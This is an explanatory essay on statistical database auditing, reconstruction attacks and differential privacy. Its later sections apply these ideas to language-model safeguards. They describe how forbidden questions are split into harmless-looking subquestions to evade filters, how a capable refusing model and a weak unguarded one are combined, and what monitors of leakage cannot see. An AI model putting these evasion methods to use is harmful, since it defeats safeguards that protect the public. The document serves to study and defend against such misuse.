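Whether an answer is safe can depend on its value. If a query counts how many of two patients are ill, an answer of 1 doesn't reveal which one is, but an answer of 2 reveals both diagnoses. Shmatikov notes that an auditor for yes-or-no data that ignored the actual values would have to treat every count as a threat, since any group might be all ones. An auditor could instead check the true answer and refuse only when that answer is unsafe. This works for an offline auditor, which reports to the administrator, but an online auditor's refusal goes to the user and can reveal information about the answer.

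Shmatikov illustrates the problem with two examples from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. In one, a database holds three real numbers, $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$. A user asks for their sum and gets 15, then asks for the largest and gets a refusal. The largest of three numbers that add up to 15 is at least 5. If it were more than 5, the answer would not have revealed any of the three values, and the auditor would have allowed it. The user can therefore infer from the refusal that all three numbers are 5, just as they could have from the answer.

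The other example has values between 0 and 100, and the auditor tries to stop users from placing any of them within an interval of width 1. A user asks for $d_1+d_2$, and the auditor refuses. It refuses only if the sum is at most 1 or at least 199, so the user can infer that both values lie between 0 and 1 or both lie between 99 and 100. The user then asks for $d_2+d_3$. The auditor answers 50, because that answer alone shows only that each value is at most 50. But this rules out $d_2$ being near 100, so $d_1$ and $d_2$ are between 0 and 1, and $d_3$ is between 49 and 50. The auditor's log contained only one harmless answer because it did not record what the refusal had revealed.

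These cases rely on unusual data, but a user can also extract values from ordinary data in this way. Suppose an auditor applies the rule for maximums to the true answers. The user asks for the highest salary among Adams, Baker, Engel and Grady, and gets 20. The next query leaves out Adams. The true answer is 18, which would show that Adams earns 20, so the auditor refuses. If anyone else had been the top earner, the auditor would have answered 20 again, so the refusal itself reveals that Adams earns 20. If the auditor had answered, the user could have left out Baker next.

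If four people with different salaries are placed in random order, there is a 50% chance that the top earner is one of the two people left out. A user who divides the whole database into groups of four can therefore expect to learn one exact salary from half the groups, or an eighth of all the salaries, even though no answer compromised anyone. Refusals by AI models can also reveal information, as the developer who mapped Claude's safeguards discovered.

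Xiong argues that refusing some harmless queries at random, so that a refusal no longer proves anything, reduces the leak but doesn't prevent it. Xiong adds that the auditor must remember which queries it refused at random, or a user could get a harmless query answered by repeating it. The auditor must also recognise a repeated query when it is reworded, which can be a hard problem in its own right.

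### Simulatable auditing

In 2005 Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Nissim proposed a stricter remedy. An auditor is simulatable if a user could predict every one of its refusals. Let $q_1,\dots,q_{t+1}$ be the queries so far, including the new one, let $a_1,\dots,a_t$ be the earlier answers, and let $X$ be the actual data. The auditor's decision $D$ may seem to depend on all of these, but there must be a procedure $S$ that reaches the same decision without $X$ and without the new answer:

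$$D(q_1,\dots,q_{t+1};\,a_1,\dots,a_t;\,X)=S(q_1,\dots,q_{t+1};\,a_1,\dots,a_t).$$

A simulatable auditor's refusals reveal nothing because it makes the same decision for every database that fits the earlier answers. As far as the user knows, any of these databases could be the real one, and a refusal rules out none of them. The user could have predicted the refusal before sending the query. In the leaking examples, the auditor would have refused for some of these databases and answered for the rest, so its refusal ruled out the rest.

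Audit Expert, which Xiong lists as simulatable, meets this condition without any changes. Its matrix records who was in each query and never uses the totals. For sums of unrestricted real numbers, ignoring the totals causes no extra refusals, because whether a new total isolates someone depends only on the query sets. Xiong also counts the rules on query set size and overlap as simulatable, which is true only if the user already knows which people a description covers. Otherwise, refusing a query because of its size would reveal that the group was very small or very large.

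For other queries, Xiong gives a general method in which the auditor considers every database that fits the past answers and refuses if the new answer from any of them would reveal a value. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim showed that an auditor can do this for maximum queries under the classical definition of compromise, in which a user learns an exact value. There are infinitely many possible answers, but the rule for maximums depends only on how the answers compare with one another, so the auditor needs to try only the earlier answers and one value from each interval between or beyond them.

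In the example with four salaries and a maximum of 20, the simulatable auditor refuses any query that leaves out just one person, whoever the top earner is, so a refusal no longer identifies Adams as the top earner. The auditor can still answer a query that leaves out two people. An answer of 20 means the top earner is one of the two who remain, and a lower answer means the top earner is one of the two left out, but the user can't tell which of the two it is.

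To keep its refusals from leaking information, the auditor must also refuse some safe queries. After giving the sum of three numbers, it must always refuse to give their maximum, because if the three are equal, the maximum would reveal them all. If the values come from any continuous distribution, the probability that they are equal is zero, so practically every such refusal denies an honest user a safe answer.

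The recipe fails altogether for bounded values if the definition of compromise includes narrow intervals. If values lie between 0 and 100, the sum $d_1+d_2$ could be 0, which would reveal both. An auditor following the recipe therefore refuses the query and, by the same reasoning, every other sum. Yet if the two values are independent and equally likely to be anywhere in the range, the chance that their sum is at most 1 or at least 199 is only one in 10,000.

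Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim therefore added a probabilistic definition of compromise. Before any queries, a user assigns some probability to the event that a value $x_i$ lies in a small interval $I$. Privacy holds as long as the answers do not change this probability very much:

$$\frac{P(x_i\in I\mid \text{answers})}{P(x_i\in I)}\approx 1.$$

They showed that an auditor can handle sums in a simulatable way under this definition. The auditor draws random databases that fit the earlier answers, computes each one's answer to the new query, and estimates how far that answer would shift the user's beliefs. It refuses if a large shift is too likely. Because the auditor uses no real data beyond the answers already given, a user with the same assumptions could run the same calculation.

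This solves the problem of the sum that might be 0, but it allows a breach in the rare case that the auditor ignores. It also requires the administrator to guess what users believed beforehand. If a user already knows that salaries in one department are all close to 20, an auditor that assigns equal probability to every salary from 0 to 100 will miscalculate what the user learns from an answer. Computing time is another obstacle, and Xiong calls simulatable algorithms "computationally prohibitive".

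### Later auditors and the limit on answers

*Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* applies the principle to queries about personal facts. It rejects a query if the answer would lead an attacker to assign a probability of more than 0.15 to the true secret. Suppose the attacker thinks that someone is equally likely to be any age from 21 to 40, and asks whether the person is between 24 and 27. A yes would leave four ages with a probability of 0.25 each, while a no would leave sixteen with a probability of about 0.06 each. A system that checked only the true age would reject the query exactly when the answer was yes, so the rejection would reveal the answer. The proposed system checks the policy against every possible age, so it rejects this query for everyone.

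*Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (Lu, Vaidya and colleagues, 2014) describes an auditor that computes everything a refusal reveals and uses it, along with the earlier answers, to check the next query. It handles a mixture of sums, maximums, minimums and deviations by solving a series of optimisation problems. In Nissim's example with intervals, an auditor of this kind would take into account that the refusal had placed $d_1$ and $d_2$ near one end of the range. It would then detect that answering 50 to the next query reveals all three values.

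Keeping such a record is not enough in the example with the sum and the maximum, because the user can work out all three numbers as soon as the auditor refuses, before the refusal is recorded. An auditor has to consider what a refusal would reveal before it refuses. When both the answer and the refusal would reveal a secret, the auditor can protect it only by also refusing in other cases, as a simulatable auditor does.

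How many safe queries a cautious auditor blocks depends heavily on what users ask. *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* (Nabar, Marthi and colleagues, 2006) found that an auditor of sums on a large database can keep answering with few refusals. This is plausible because a typical sum covers many people, so isolating any one of them takes a great many independent answers.

In a database of $n$ records, $n$ independent sums determine every value, so the auditor can answer at most $n-1$ of them while the records stay the same. For the college, the limit is eleven. For a database of 10,000 people it is 9,999, but a program could send that many queries in an afternoon. After that, the auditor could give only exact answers that users could already calculate for themselves.

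## Noisy answers, reconstruction and query budgets

Many researchers do not need exact answers. A researcher comparing how common diabetes is in two districts can work with counts that are off by five. An error of that size would have hidden the difference of one that exposed the patient on the ward. An administrator can therefore give inexact answers instead of refusing, but has to decide how large the errors should be.

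### Random samples and averaging

Denning, in *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries*, proposed in 1980 that a database calculate each statistic from a random sample of the query set. As the system finds records that match the user's description, it keeps each one with probability $p$, and it works out the frequency or average from the records it kept. For a group of $g$ people, the typical relative error of a frequency is

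$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p\,g}}.$$

For a group of 100, this is 10 per cent if the system keeps half the records and 2.6 per cent if it keeps 15 out of every 16.

Such errors make trackers inaccurate because trackers isolate a single record by subtracting one large total from another. In Denning's simulated tracker attacks on a database of 1,000 records, with $p=15/16$, the average error in estimating an individual's value was more than five times the value itself.

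If the system drew a new sample every time, a user could repeat a query and average the answers. When the errors are independent and have standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $m$ answers has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt m$. With $\sigma=4$, about 246 repetitions are enough to identify a whole number with 95 per cent confidence.

Denning therefore made the sample depend on the wording of the query, so that the same query always gets the same answer. But users can get a different sample by rewording the query, for example from "men over 50" to "men who are over 50 or pregnant", which describes the same people. To find the size of a group of 100 to within one person, a user would need about 1,500 rewordings at $p=1/2$, but only 100 at $p=15/16$. Denning thought needing this many queries would stop someone typing them by hand, but perhaps not someone using a computer to generate them.

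The system could instead choose the sample according to which records are in the query set, so that a reworded query would return the same answer. A user could still divide the group in different ways. For example, the number of women is the number who are pregnant plus the number who are not, and also the number under 20 plus the number aged 20 or over. Each division gives a new estimate with new errors. Denning suggested that an administrator might have to monitor users for such systematic attacks.

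Almost forty years later, Asghar and Kaafar (2019), in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*, found a similar weakness in TableBuilder, the Australian Bureau of Statistics' online tool for census data. TableBuilder adds a small error within fixed limits, returns zero for very small counts, and always gives the same error for the same set of people. Asghar and Kaafar combined queries about different sets of people so that each combination had the same true answer, then averaged the results to cancel the errors. They tested the attack on invented data because the real census data is highly sensitive. When errors were at most 2, they recovered the exact count for each of more than a hundred values of an attribute, using 400 queries per value. They also recovered counts that the tool had replaced with zero. They argue that the soundest remedy is to increase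 the noise as the number of queries grows.

### The reconstruction theorem

Averaging needs many estimates of the same number, but a user can also combine rough answers about quite different groups. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved how much error a database needs to withstand this. In their model, each of $n$ people has a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user can ask how many people in any chosen group have a 1, and every answer is within $E$ of the truth. The theorem covers two regimes:

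- If $E=o(n)$, meaning that $E/n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, a user who can make exponentially many queries can recover all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the bits.
- If $E=o(\sqrt n)$, a user can do the same with polynomially many queries and polynomial computing time, with a probability that approaches 1.

The errors can be random or fixed, or the database's designer can choose them to mislead the user as much as possible. Only their size matters, so the theorem still applies if a repeated query always gets the same error.

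For example, suppose a ward has four patients with secret bits $w$, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The user knows that every answer is off by at most 1.

| Query | True count | Answer | What the user can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w+x+y$ | 2 | 3 | At least 2 |
| $w+x+z$ | 2 | 3 | At least 2 |
| $w+y+z$ | 1 | 0 | At most 1 |
| $x+y+z$ | 1 | 0 | At most 1 |

If $y$ were 1, the last two rows would force $w$, $x$ and $z$ to be 0, but then $w+x+y$ would be only 1, which contradicts the first row. So $y=0$, and the same reasoning gives $z=0$. The first row then requires $w=x=1$, so the four answers together reveal all four diagnoses even though every answer was wrong.

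The user was lucky with these errors. If the answers had been correct, ten of the sixteen possible combinations would still have fitted them. In a larger database, the user can make up for bad luck by asking about more groups.

The proof for exponentially many queries uses the same process of elimination. The user asks about all $2^n$ groups and picks any set of bits that fits every answer to within $E$. At least one set fits, because the true bits do. In the group of people for whom the user's guess is 1 but the truth is 0, the true count is 0, so the answer was at most $E$. The guess can fit that answer only if the group has at most $2E$ members. By the same argument, at most $2E$ people have a guess of 0 and a true value of 1. The guess is therefore wrong for at most $4E$ people. In a database of 400 people with errors of at most 1, the user would get at least 396 right.

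Nobody can make $2^{400}$ queries, so the other regime matters more in practice. Suppose a guess is wrong for a tenth of the people. In a randomly chosen group, some of these mistakes raise the count and others lower it, typically leaving a difference on the order of $\sqrt n$. If $E$ is much smaller than that, each random query has a good chance of ruling the guess out, and polynomially many queries rule out all the bad guesses.

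Checking every guess individually would take too long, so the attacker allows each bit to be any number between 0 and 1, finds numbers that fit the answers, and rounds each to 0 or 1. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, can find these numbers quickly.

For a database of 10,000 people, $\sqrt n$ is 100, or 1 per cent of the total. This figure is only a guide, because the theorem describes how the necessary error grows with $n$ and does not set an exact threshold for any one database.

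### Differential privacy

The theorem shows when noise is too small, but an administrator also needs a way to tell when there is enough. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith proposed a standard called differential privacy. It compares two neighbouring databases, $D_0$ and $D_1$, which are identical except for one person's record. Murtagh and Vadhan (2015), in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, give the definition in its general form. A randomised procedure $M$ for answering queries is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for all neighbouring databases and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

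$$P[M(D_0)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D_1)\in S]+\delta.$$

The number $\varepsilon$ limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any output, and $\delta$ is a very small allowance for exceptions to this limit. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, changing one record can raise a probability by at most 10.5 per cent of its value. Someone who knew every other record and thought there was a 50 per cent chance that a patient had HIV could be at most 52.5 per cent sure after seeing the answer.

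An administrator can achieve this for a count by adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $1/\varepsilon$. The noise's density falls by a factor of $e^\varepsilon$ for every step of 1 away from the centre. Changing one record changes the count by at most 1, so it changes the probability of any answer by at most that factor. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14. Noise of that size would make a count of the twelve patients on a ward useless, but would hardly matter in a survey of 10,000 people.

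If a user makes several queries and the noise in each answer is independent, the probability of the whole series of answers is the product of the individual probabilities, so the factors $e^\varepsilon$ multiply and the values of $\varepsilon$ add up. A hundred queries at $\varepsilon=0.1$ give a total $\varepsilon$ of 10.

This simple composition allows for the worst possible series of answers, which is extremely unlikely. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, points out that, for counts with Laplace noise, the worst case requires the noise to fall on the same side every time, which has a probability of $2^{-k}$ for $k$ queries. Usually some answers point towards the truth and others away from it, so part of the loss cancels. Advanced composition uses this fact. For $k$ queries that each satisfy the definition with $\delta=0$, the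 total is at most

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}}=\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')}+k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1),$$

where $\delta'$ is the allowance for exceptions in the series as a whole. For the same hundred queries and $\delta'=0.00001$, the two terms are 4.80 and 1.05, which makes about 5.9. A tighter version of the theorem in Smith (2025), in *Lecture 10*, roughly halves the second term and brings the total down to 5.3. For short series, simple addition can be better: ten queries give 1 by addition and 1.6 by the first advanced formula.

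Even 5.9 is a weak guarantee. Leaving aside the exceptions, it would allow someone's confidence that a patient has HIV to rise from 50 to 99.7 per cent. The real loss may be much smaller than this limit, but an administrator who wanted a strong guarantee would have to add more noise or answer fewer queries.

### The query budget

Because the losses add up, an administrator can set a total in advance and let each answer use up part of it. Steinke compares this to dividing up a sum of money, where a larger share for one statistic makes it more accurate but leaves less for the others. With a total of $\varepsilon=1$ and simple composition, one count would have an error of about 1.4, while a hundred counts would each have an error of about 141. Under advanced composition, the error grows with the square root of the number of queries rather than in proportion to it, apart from a factor that depends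 on $\delta'$. For about $n$ queries, the noise therefore has to be on the order of $\sqrt n$, close to the level below which Dinur and Nissim's attack works.

A lecture from OpenDP, an open-source differential privacy software project, presents the budget as a filter. Each query has its own $\varepsilon$. If enough of the budget is left, the system subtracts the query's $\varepsilon$ and answers; otherwise it refuses. As with a simulatable auditor, users can predict refusals, because they know how much of the budget is left. But the filter doesn't need to compute what the earlier answers imply together.

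Murtagh and Vadhan proved that computing the tightest bound on the total privacy loss is #P-complete when queries have different values of $\varepsilon$, so an efficient exact method is very unlikely. They also found an efficient approximation and built it into a tool that lets researchers divide a budget among the statistics they want. An administrator can safely overestimate the loss, but this wastes some of the budget.

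The guarantee holds regardless of why a user is asking or what the user already knows, because the definition compares the outputs from two databases and makes no assumptions about the person who reads them. A blackmailer and a medical researcher who send the same query therefore use the same amount of the budget. No later calculation on the answers can increase the loss. In Murtagh and Vadhan's version, an adversary can even choose each query after seeing all the previous answers.

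For the same reason, the system cannot make an exception for the researcher once the budget has run out. A strict budget, like a cap on the number of queries, also has to cover all accounts together. If ten accounts with a budget of 1 each pool their answers, simple composition guarantees only that the total is at most 10.

The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census, largely because it realised its older methods might be open to reconstruction, according to *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (Cohen and Nissim, 2018). Large technology companies also use differential privacy. NIST, the US standards agency, considers it relatively mature but warns that a lack of standards makes it harder to use well.

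### Diffix, a system without a budget

Aircloak tried to avoid these restrictions with Diffix, a commercial system that offered unlimited queries with little noise. According to *When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018), Diffix added two random numbers for every condition in a query, such as "age = 37". One depended on the condition, and the other also depended on which people matched the whole query. This "sticky" noise stayed the same when a user repeated the query, so averaging the answers did not remove it. Diffix also suppressed counts for very small groups.

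From December 2017 to May 2018, Aircloak offered prizes of up to $5,000 for successful attacks on Diffix. Cohen and Nissim tried reconstruction on a real table of 827 loans from a Czech bank. They knew the clients' identification numbers and wanted to find out which loans had a particular status. Diffix added noise for each condition in a query, so selecting a random group of clients in the usual way would have made the answers very inaccurate. They avoided this by using arithmetic on the identification numbers to select groups that were random enough.

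The attack targeted four ranges of identification numbers, each containing between 73 and 142 loans, using 3,500 queries per range. The noise had a standard deviation of about 4, well below the square root of the number of loans. The linear program reconstructed all four ranges perfectly.

Simulations suggested that Cohen and Nissim had used more queries than they needed. With 100 records and the same amount of noise, 1,150 queries gave an average accuracy above 95 per cent, and 2,050 gave above 99 per cent. Each simulated problem took less than four seconds to solve on a laptop.

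Gadotti and colleagues exploited the noise added to answers, part of which depended on which people matched a query and so carried information about them. By comparing answers to related queries, an attacker could cancel some of the noise and use the rest to infer a person's private attribute. On four real datasets, the attack worked for at least 93 per cent of the people, with an accuracy of 93 to 97 per cent and a median of 304 queries per person. A version limited to 32 queries per person targeted about 55 per cent of the people and was right 92 per cent of the time. A cap on the number of queries would therefore have to be very low to stop the attack, whereas a privacy budget also accounts for how much each answer can reveal.

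Aircloak reported that it had fixed both weaknesses. A later version, described in *Diffix Elm* (2022), no longer lets users specify which people a count includes, an ability the original reconstruction attack requires. But fixing known attacks does not rule out new attacks, which are getting easier to find. *QueryCheetah* (Stevanoski, Cretu and de Montjoye, 2024) automated the search for attacks on such systems. Its method was 18 times faster than the best earlier automated approach and also found ways around ad hoc defences.

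### Can noise hide a capability?

Microsoft's *Database Privacy* explains that differential privacy makes a system behave essentially the same whether or not the data include any one individual or small group. For an AI model, the protected record can be a single training document, such as a patient's medical notes. A developer who adds suitable noise during training can limit what the model's answers reveal about that document.

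None of the works discussed above applies this guarantee to a model's capabilities, so what follows is inferred from the definitions. A model that can find security flaws in software probably learned to do so from thousands of documents. Removing one of them would barely affect the skill, so differential privacy would allow the model to keep displaying it. For a group of documents, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the group's size. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ per document, the total for 10,000 documents is 1,000, which in practice permits anything.

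A provider could instead compare two models that are identical except that only one has the dangerous capability. Suppose the capable model writes a working attack program in 90 per cent of attempts and the other in 1 per cent. To satisfy the definition with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, the provider would have to add so much noise that the capable model succeeded at most 1.1 per cent of the time. The noise would make the model as useless to a security firm testing its own network as to a criminal. A hospital can publish accurate statistics while protecting each patient because the statistics barely depend on any one patient, but a model's useful answers depend on the capability that the provider wants to hide.

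Adding less noise would not be a good compromise, because users can often test a model's answers. If a provider spoiled half of all programs at random, a user who asked ten times would have a 99.9 per cent chance of getting at least one working program. The provider could return the same spoiled program each time a request was repeated, but it would then have to recognise reworded versions of the request, much as Denning's system did.

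The reconstruction theorem does not apply directly either, because it concerns counts of secret bits, and limits on detecting model extraction need separate arguments. A budget looks more promising, since a provider that deducted the same amount from every user's budget for the same answer would not have to distinguish engineers from criminals. But differential privacy calculates that amount from the noise added to each answer. A provider would need another way to measure how far an answer advances a forbidden task, and even the leakage bounds that researchers have derived for language models require a precise definition of the secret.

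## What counts as a breach when the secret is a capability

The administrator of a salary database knows before any queries arrive that the secrets are the employees' salaries, and can calculate which answers would reveal them. A company that runs a language model has no such list of secrets and no such way to calculate what reveals them, so it has to define a breach before it can look for one.

### What a monitor lacks

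A few of a language model's secrets do fit the old pattern. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) deals with a definite secret, such as a string of digits, in the text that a model is working from. The adversary sends a fixed number of ordinary messages and then has to guess whether some statement about the secret is true. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, count the leak in bits. If $T$ is the hidden property and $Z$ is what the user sees after one query, the mutual information $I(Z;T)$ is the average number of bits that the query reveals about $T$. To guess $T$ with an error rate of at most $\eta$, a user needs at least

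$$\frac{\log_2(1/\eta)}{I(Z;T)}$$

queries. At a hundredth of a bit per query, an error rate of one in a thousand takes about 1,000 queries, and one in a million takes only about 2,000. In experiments on seven models, attackers who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries, while those who could also read the model's full reasoning needed a few dozen.

Both approaches start from a secret that somebody has already defined. But a capability combines facts, judgement and practice, and nobody can list all the texts that would help someone acquire it.

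Free text adds a further problem because the same advice can take countless forms, whereas a total of 60 gives a user one equation. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) show in *LLM Censorship* that, in theory, a provider that judges replies by their meaning must permit either every reply or none if it doesn't know which codes a user holds. Under such a rule, a coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden for anyone who can decode it. For any harmless reply, some code turns a forbidden text into exactly that reply, so the provider would have to forbid the harmless reply too, and every other reply for the same reason.

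The theorem assumes that the model can apply any code a user describes, and it covers only filters that read the output. A filter on the input may catch the user's description of the code. The result is a good reason not to rely on output filters alone, but it doesn't show that monitoring is hopeless.

An auditor also has to account for what users already know. In Audit Expert, the administrator could add that knowledge to the matrix as an extra row. For a language model, that row would have to cover the user's education, library and other software.

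Honest users ask the same questions as adversaries. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of phishing in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*. A phishing email is an ordinary email with a link to a malicious page. The model that writes the email never sees the page, so developers can't make it refuse to write phishing emails without making it refuse to write emails altogether.

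In the hardest case, a student and an adversary send a model the same twenty questions about an industrial process, in the same order, and get the same answers. The student wants to pass an exam, while the adversary wants to use the process for something the provider forbids. Any rule based only on the text must count both conversations as breaches or neither.

| A breach occurs when | Who commits one | What the definition misses |
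|---|---|---|
| a reply is a forbidden text | Neither | Harm that a user assembles from permitted replies |
| a user gains forbidden information | Both, or only the student if the adversary already knew the answers | Help other than information, such as saved labour |
| a user can do more harm than other sources would have allowed | Both, unless a library or another model would have served as well | Misuse of help that is easy to get elsewhere |
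| a user intends harm | Only the adversary | Anyone who hides their purpose |

### Forbidden text

The simplest definition needs only a set $P$ of permissible texts. In Glukhov and colleagues' formal version, a filter passes on any text in $P$ and replaces any other text with one from $P$, such as a refusal. This definition suits texts and images that do harm however they are used. AI Snake Oil gives sexual images of children as an example. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues more generally that some safety measures belong in the model itself.

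For most subjects, the provider has to draw the boundary of $P$ somewhere between a general explanation and detailed instructions. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI moved this boundary. OpenAI's o3 model had learned to refuse requests based on their apparent purpose. Given two requests for the same technical figures about igniting a firework material, it answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one.

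OpenAI trained GPT-5 on the safety of its replies instead. Each reply earned a reward of $h\times s$, where $h$ scores helpfulness and $s$ scores safety, both from 0 to 1. A detailed reply with $h=0.9$ and $s=0.2$ would earn 0.18, while a general one with $h=0.5$ and $s=1$ would earn 0.5. OpenAI's policy on wrongdoing treats a reply as unsafe if it would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. The student and the adversary would both get the general reply. But the score covers one reply at a time, so twenty acceptable replies may together provide help that OpenAI would not have allowed in one.

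### Permitted parts and a forbidden whole

Glukhov and colleagues turned this worry into an argument against every filter that judges texts one at a time. It has four premises:

1. A forbidden text $w$ consists of parts $e_1,\dots,e_n$ and a structure $S$ that determines how they fit together, so $w=S(e_1,\dots,e_n)$.
2. Each part is permissible on its own.
3. The user can ask for each part in a separate conversation, where the filter sees neither the other parts nor $S$.
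4. The user knows $S$ and knows which requests will produce the parts.

The user can therefore put $w$ together even though every reply was permissible. Suppose a school's tutoring system must not write a pupil's history essay, but may explain events, suggest sources and improve a sentence. A pupil who knows how to build an essay can collect the material over several sessions and hand in an essay that the system would have refused to write.

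Any text can be divided into single letters, and a useful model must be able to print letters, so the second premise looks safe. But a user who collects letters must already have the text to know what order to put them in. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that such replies may tell the user nothing new.

They also describe the opposite extreme, in which the filter permits only two replies. If a model could encode 0 as one reply and 1 as the other, a user could in principle obtain a forbidden text one bit at a time, without knowing any of it beforehand. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 queries. Here the information comes from the model, but the user has to ask for the forbidden text in some form, and an input filter might detect the request.

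The argument therefore holds fully only in the cases that should worry a provider least. In intermediate cases, the danger depends on how much of the difficulty lies in $S$. The espionage group that Anthropic detected in 2025 evidently supplied $S$ itself, since its framework assigned the jobs and combined the results. A beginner with a vague aim has no such plan. A user may be able to get $S$ from the model too, but that takes another request, probably the most revealing one. If the replies are commands to a software tool, the tool may combine them even if no person knows $S$.

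Some forbidden answers have no useful parts. In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) used a small model to split forbidden questions into subquestions. The method often failed on cybersecurity questions because the subquestions left out context needed to answer them. It also failed on some purely factual questions, where the subquestion just repeated the forbidden question.

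A stateful monitor weakens the third premise, because it has access to all the parts that pass through one service. The 2023 paper states that such "global" methods would remain vulnerable, but it does not analyse them. Checking every combination is possible only for a very restricted model. A provider that permitted just 1,000 exchanges would have about eight trillion groups of five to check.

### Forbidden information

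*Breach by a Thousand Leaks* replaces the question of whether a reply is permissible with a measure of what the adversary learns. Let $p$ be the probability that the adversary assigns to the correct answer to a forbidden question before talking to the model, and $p'$ the probability afterwards. The impermissible information leakage is

$$p'\log_2\frac{p'}{p}.$$

The logarithm alone would give the same value for a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 as for a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, since both are ninefold. Multiplying by $p'$ gives 2.85 bits for the first and 0.03 for the second, which makes sense because an adversary who is 0.9 per cent sure still knows practically nothing. When a question has several forbidden answers, Glukhov and colleagues sum the results for all of them. They leave out permissible answers, so an adversary's increased confidence in a harmless answer does not count as a leak.

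This definition measures what a series of innocent-looking replies reveals in total, but it gives odd results for the student and the adversary. If the student starts with no idea which of four answers is right and ends up 95 per cent sure, the leakage is 1.83 bits. If the adversary was already 90 per cent sure and also reaches 95 per cent, the leakage is only 0.07 bits. A provider that set its limit at one bit would flag the student but not the adversary.

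To test the measure, Glukhov and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that safety filters had flagged. A small attacking model could send up to six queries to a larger model behind filters. Splitting the question leaked more information on average than a standard jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals), and it triggered the filters less often. These questions suit the definition because their four options supply a closed list of answers, which a real capability lacks. The specialists who wrote the original set did not consider the answers explicitly dangerous.

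A provider would want a guarantee for all possible questions, not a measurement after the fact. Glukhov and colleagues therefore define a mechanism that keeps the expected leakage from any one interaction below $\varepsilon$, whatever the user asks and whichever of a specified set of prior beliefs the user holds. They prove that the expected leakage from $k$ interactions in separate conversations is at most

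$$k\varepsilon+\sum_{j=2}^{k} I_j,$$

where $I_j$ measures how far the $j$th exchange depends on the earlier ones, given what the adversary is trying to learn. If there is no such dependence, the leaks simply add up, much as privacy losses do under simple composition. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, a hundred queries could then leak at most one bit.

The second term can matter more than the first. Suppose the secret is a single digit. One reply contains a random digit, and another contains the last digit of the sum of the secret and that random digit. Neither reply reveals anything alone, so $\varepsilon$ could be zero, but subtracting the first from the second, modulo 10, gives the secret. Adding up the leakage from each reply separately would give a total of zero for this pair. The theorem also assumes a list of queries fixed in advance, but the attacking model in the experiment wrote its second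 round of questions after reading the first answers.

The cost of a guarantee becomes clear from the simplest mechanism that provides one. With probability $t$ the provider returns the model's real answer, and otherwise it returns something safe and useless, such as an empty reply. To keep the expected leakage below $\varepsilon$, it sets

$$t=\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{L},\,1\right),$$

where $L$ is the most that any single answer could be expected to leak. Suppose $L$ is two bits and the provider will tolerate one bit over twenty independent queries. Then $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $t=0.025$, so the model answers one request in forty. Its usefulness falls to the same fraction, for the student as well as the adversary.

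A cleverer mechanism might do better, but there is a limit. Glukhov and colleagues prove that an honest user can learn at most $\varepsilon$ plus two other quantities from an answer. The first is how much uncertainty would remain about what the honest user wants to know if the forbidden answer were known. The second is how much the adversary learns from the reply about permissible answers. The first quantity is large for a cookery question, so the limit hardly matters. It is zero for the student, who wants to know exactly what the adversary wants to know. If the adversary also learns nothing about permissible answers from the reply, the student can learn at most $\varepsilon$.

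### Practical uplift and a second model

A provider might reasonably object that the student's textbook contains the same answers. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, define misuse uplift to take account of this. For a set $T$ of harmful tasks,

$$\Delta(T)=r_{\text{attack}}(T)-r_{\text{weak}}(T),$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of tasks that an adversary completes with help from a strong, guarded model, and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share that a weak model without safeguards completes alone. If other sources already suffice, the uplift is zero.

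One of the paper's examples shows how this can conflict with common sense. In January 2025, someone detonated a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel after asking ChatGPT, among other things, how fast certain ammunition travels and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A search engine could have answered both questions, so the answers probably provided little uplift. Most people would still call this misuse, and a provider that knew the purpose would surely have wanted to intervene.

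Comparing a strong model with a weak one also doesn't show what an adversary can do with both. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. Many harmful tasks can be split into a difficult but harmless part and an easy but harmful part. The adversary gives the difficult part to a capable model that refuses harmful requests, and the harmful part to a weak model that refuses little. Neither model's safeguards fail, because the capable one never receives a harmful request.

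One of their experiments used 300 tasks that each called for a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the capable model, completed none alone because it nearly always refused. The table shows how often each weak model succeeded alone, taking the better of two methods, and how often it succeeded with Opus.

| Weak model | Alone | With Claude 3 Opus | Difference in percentage points |
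|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 10.0% | 10.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% | 39.4 |
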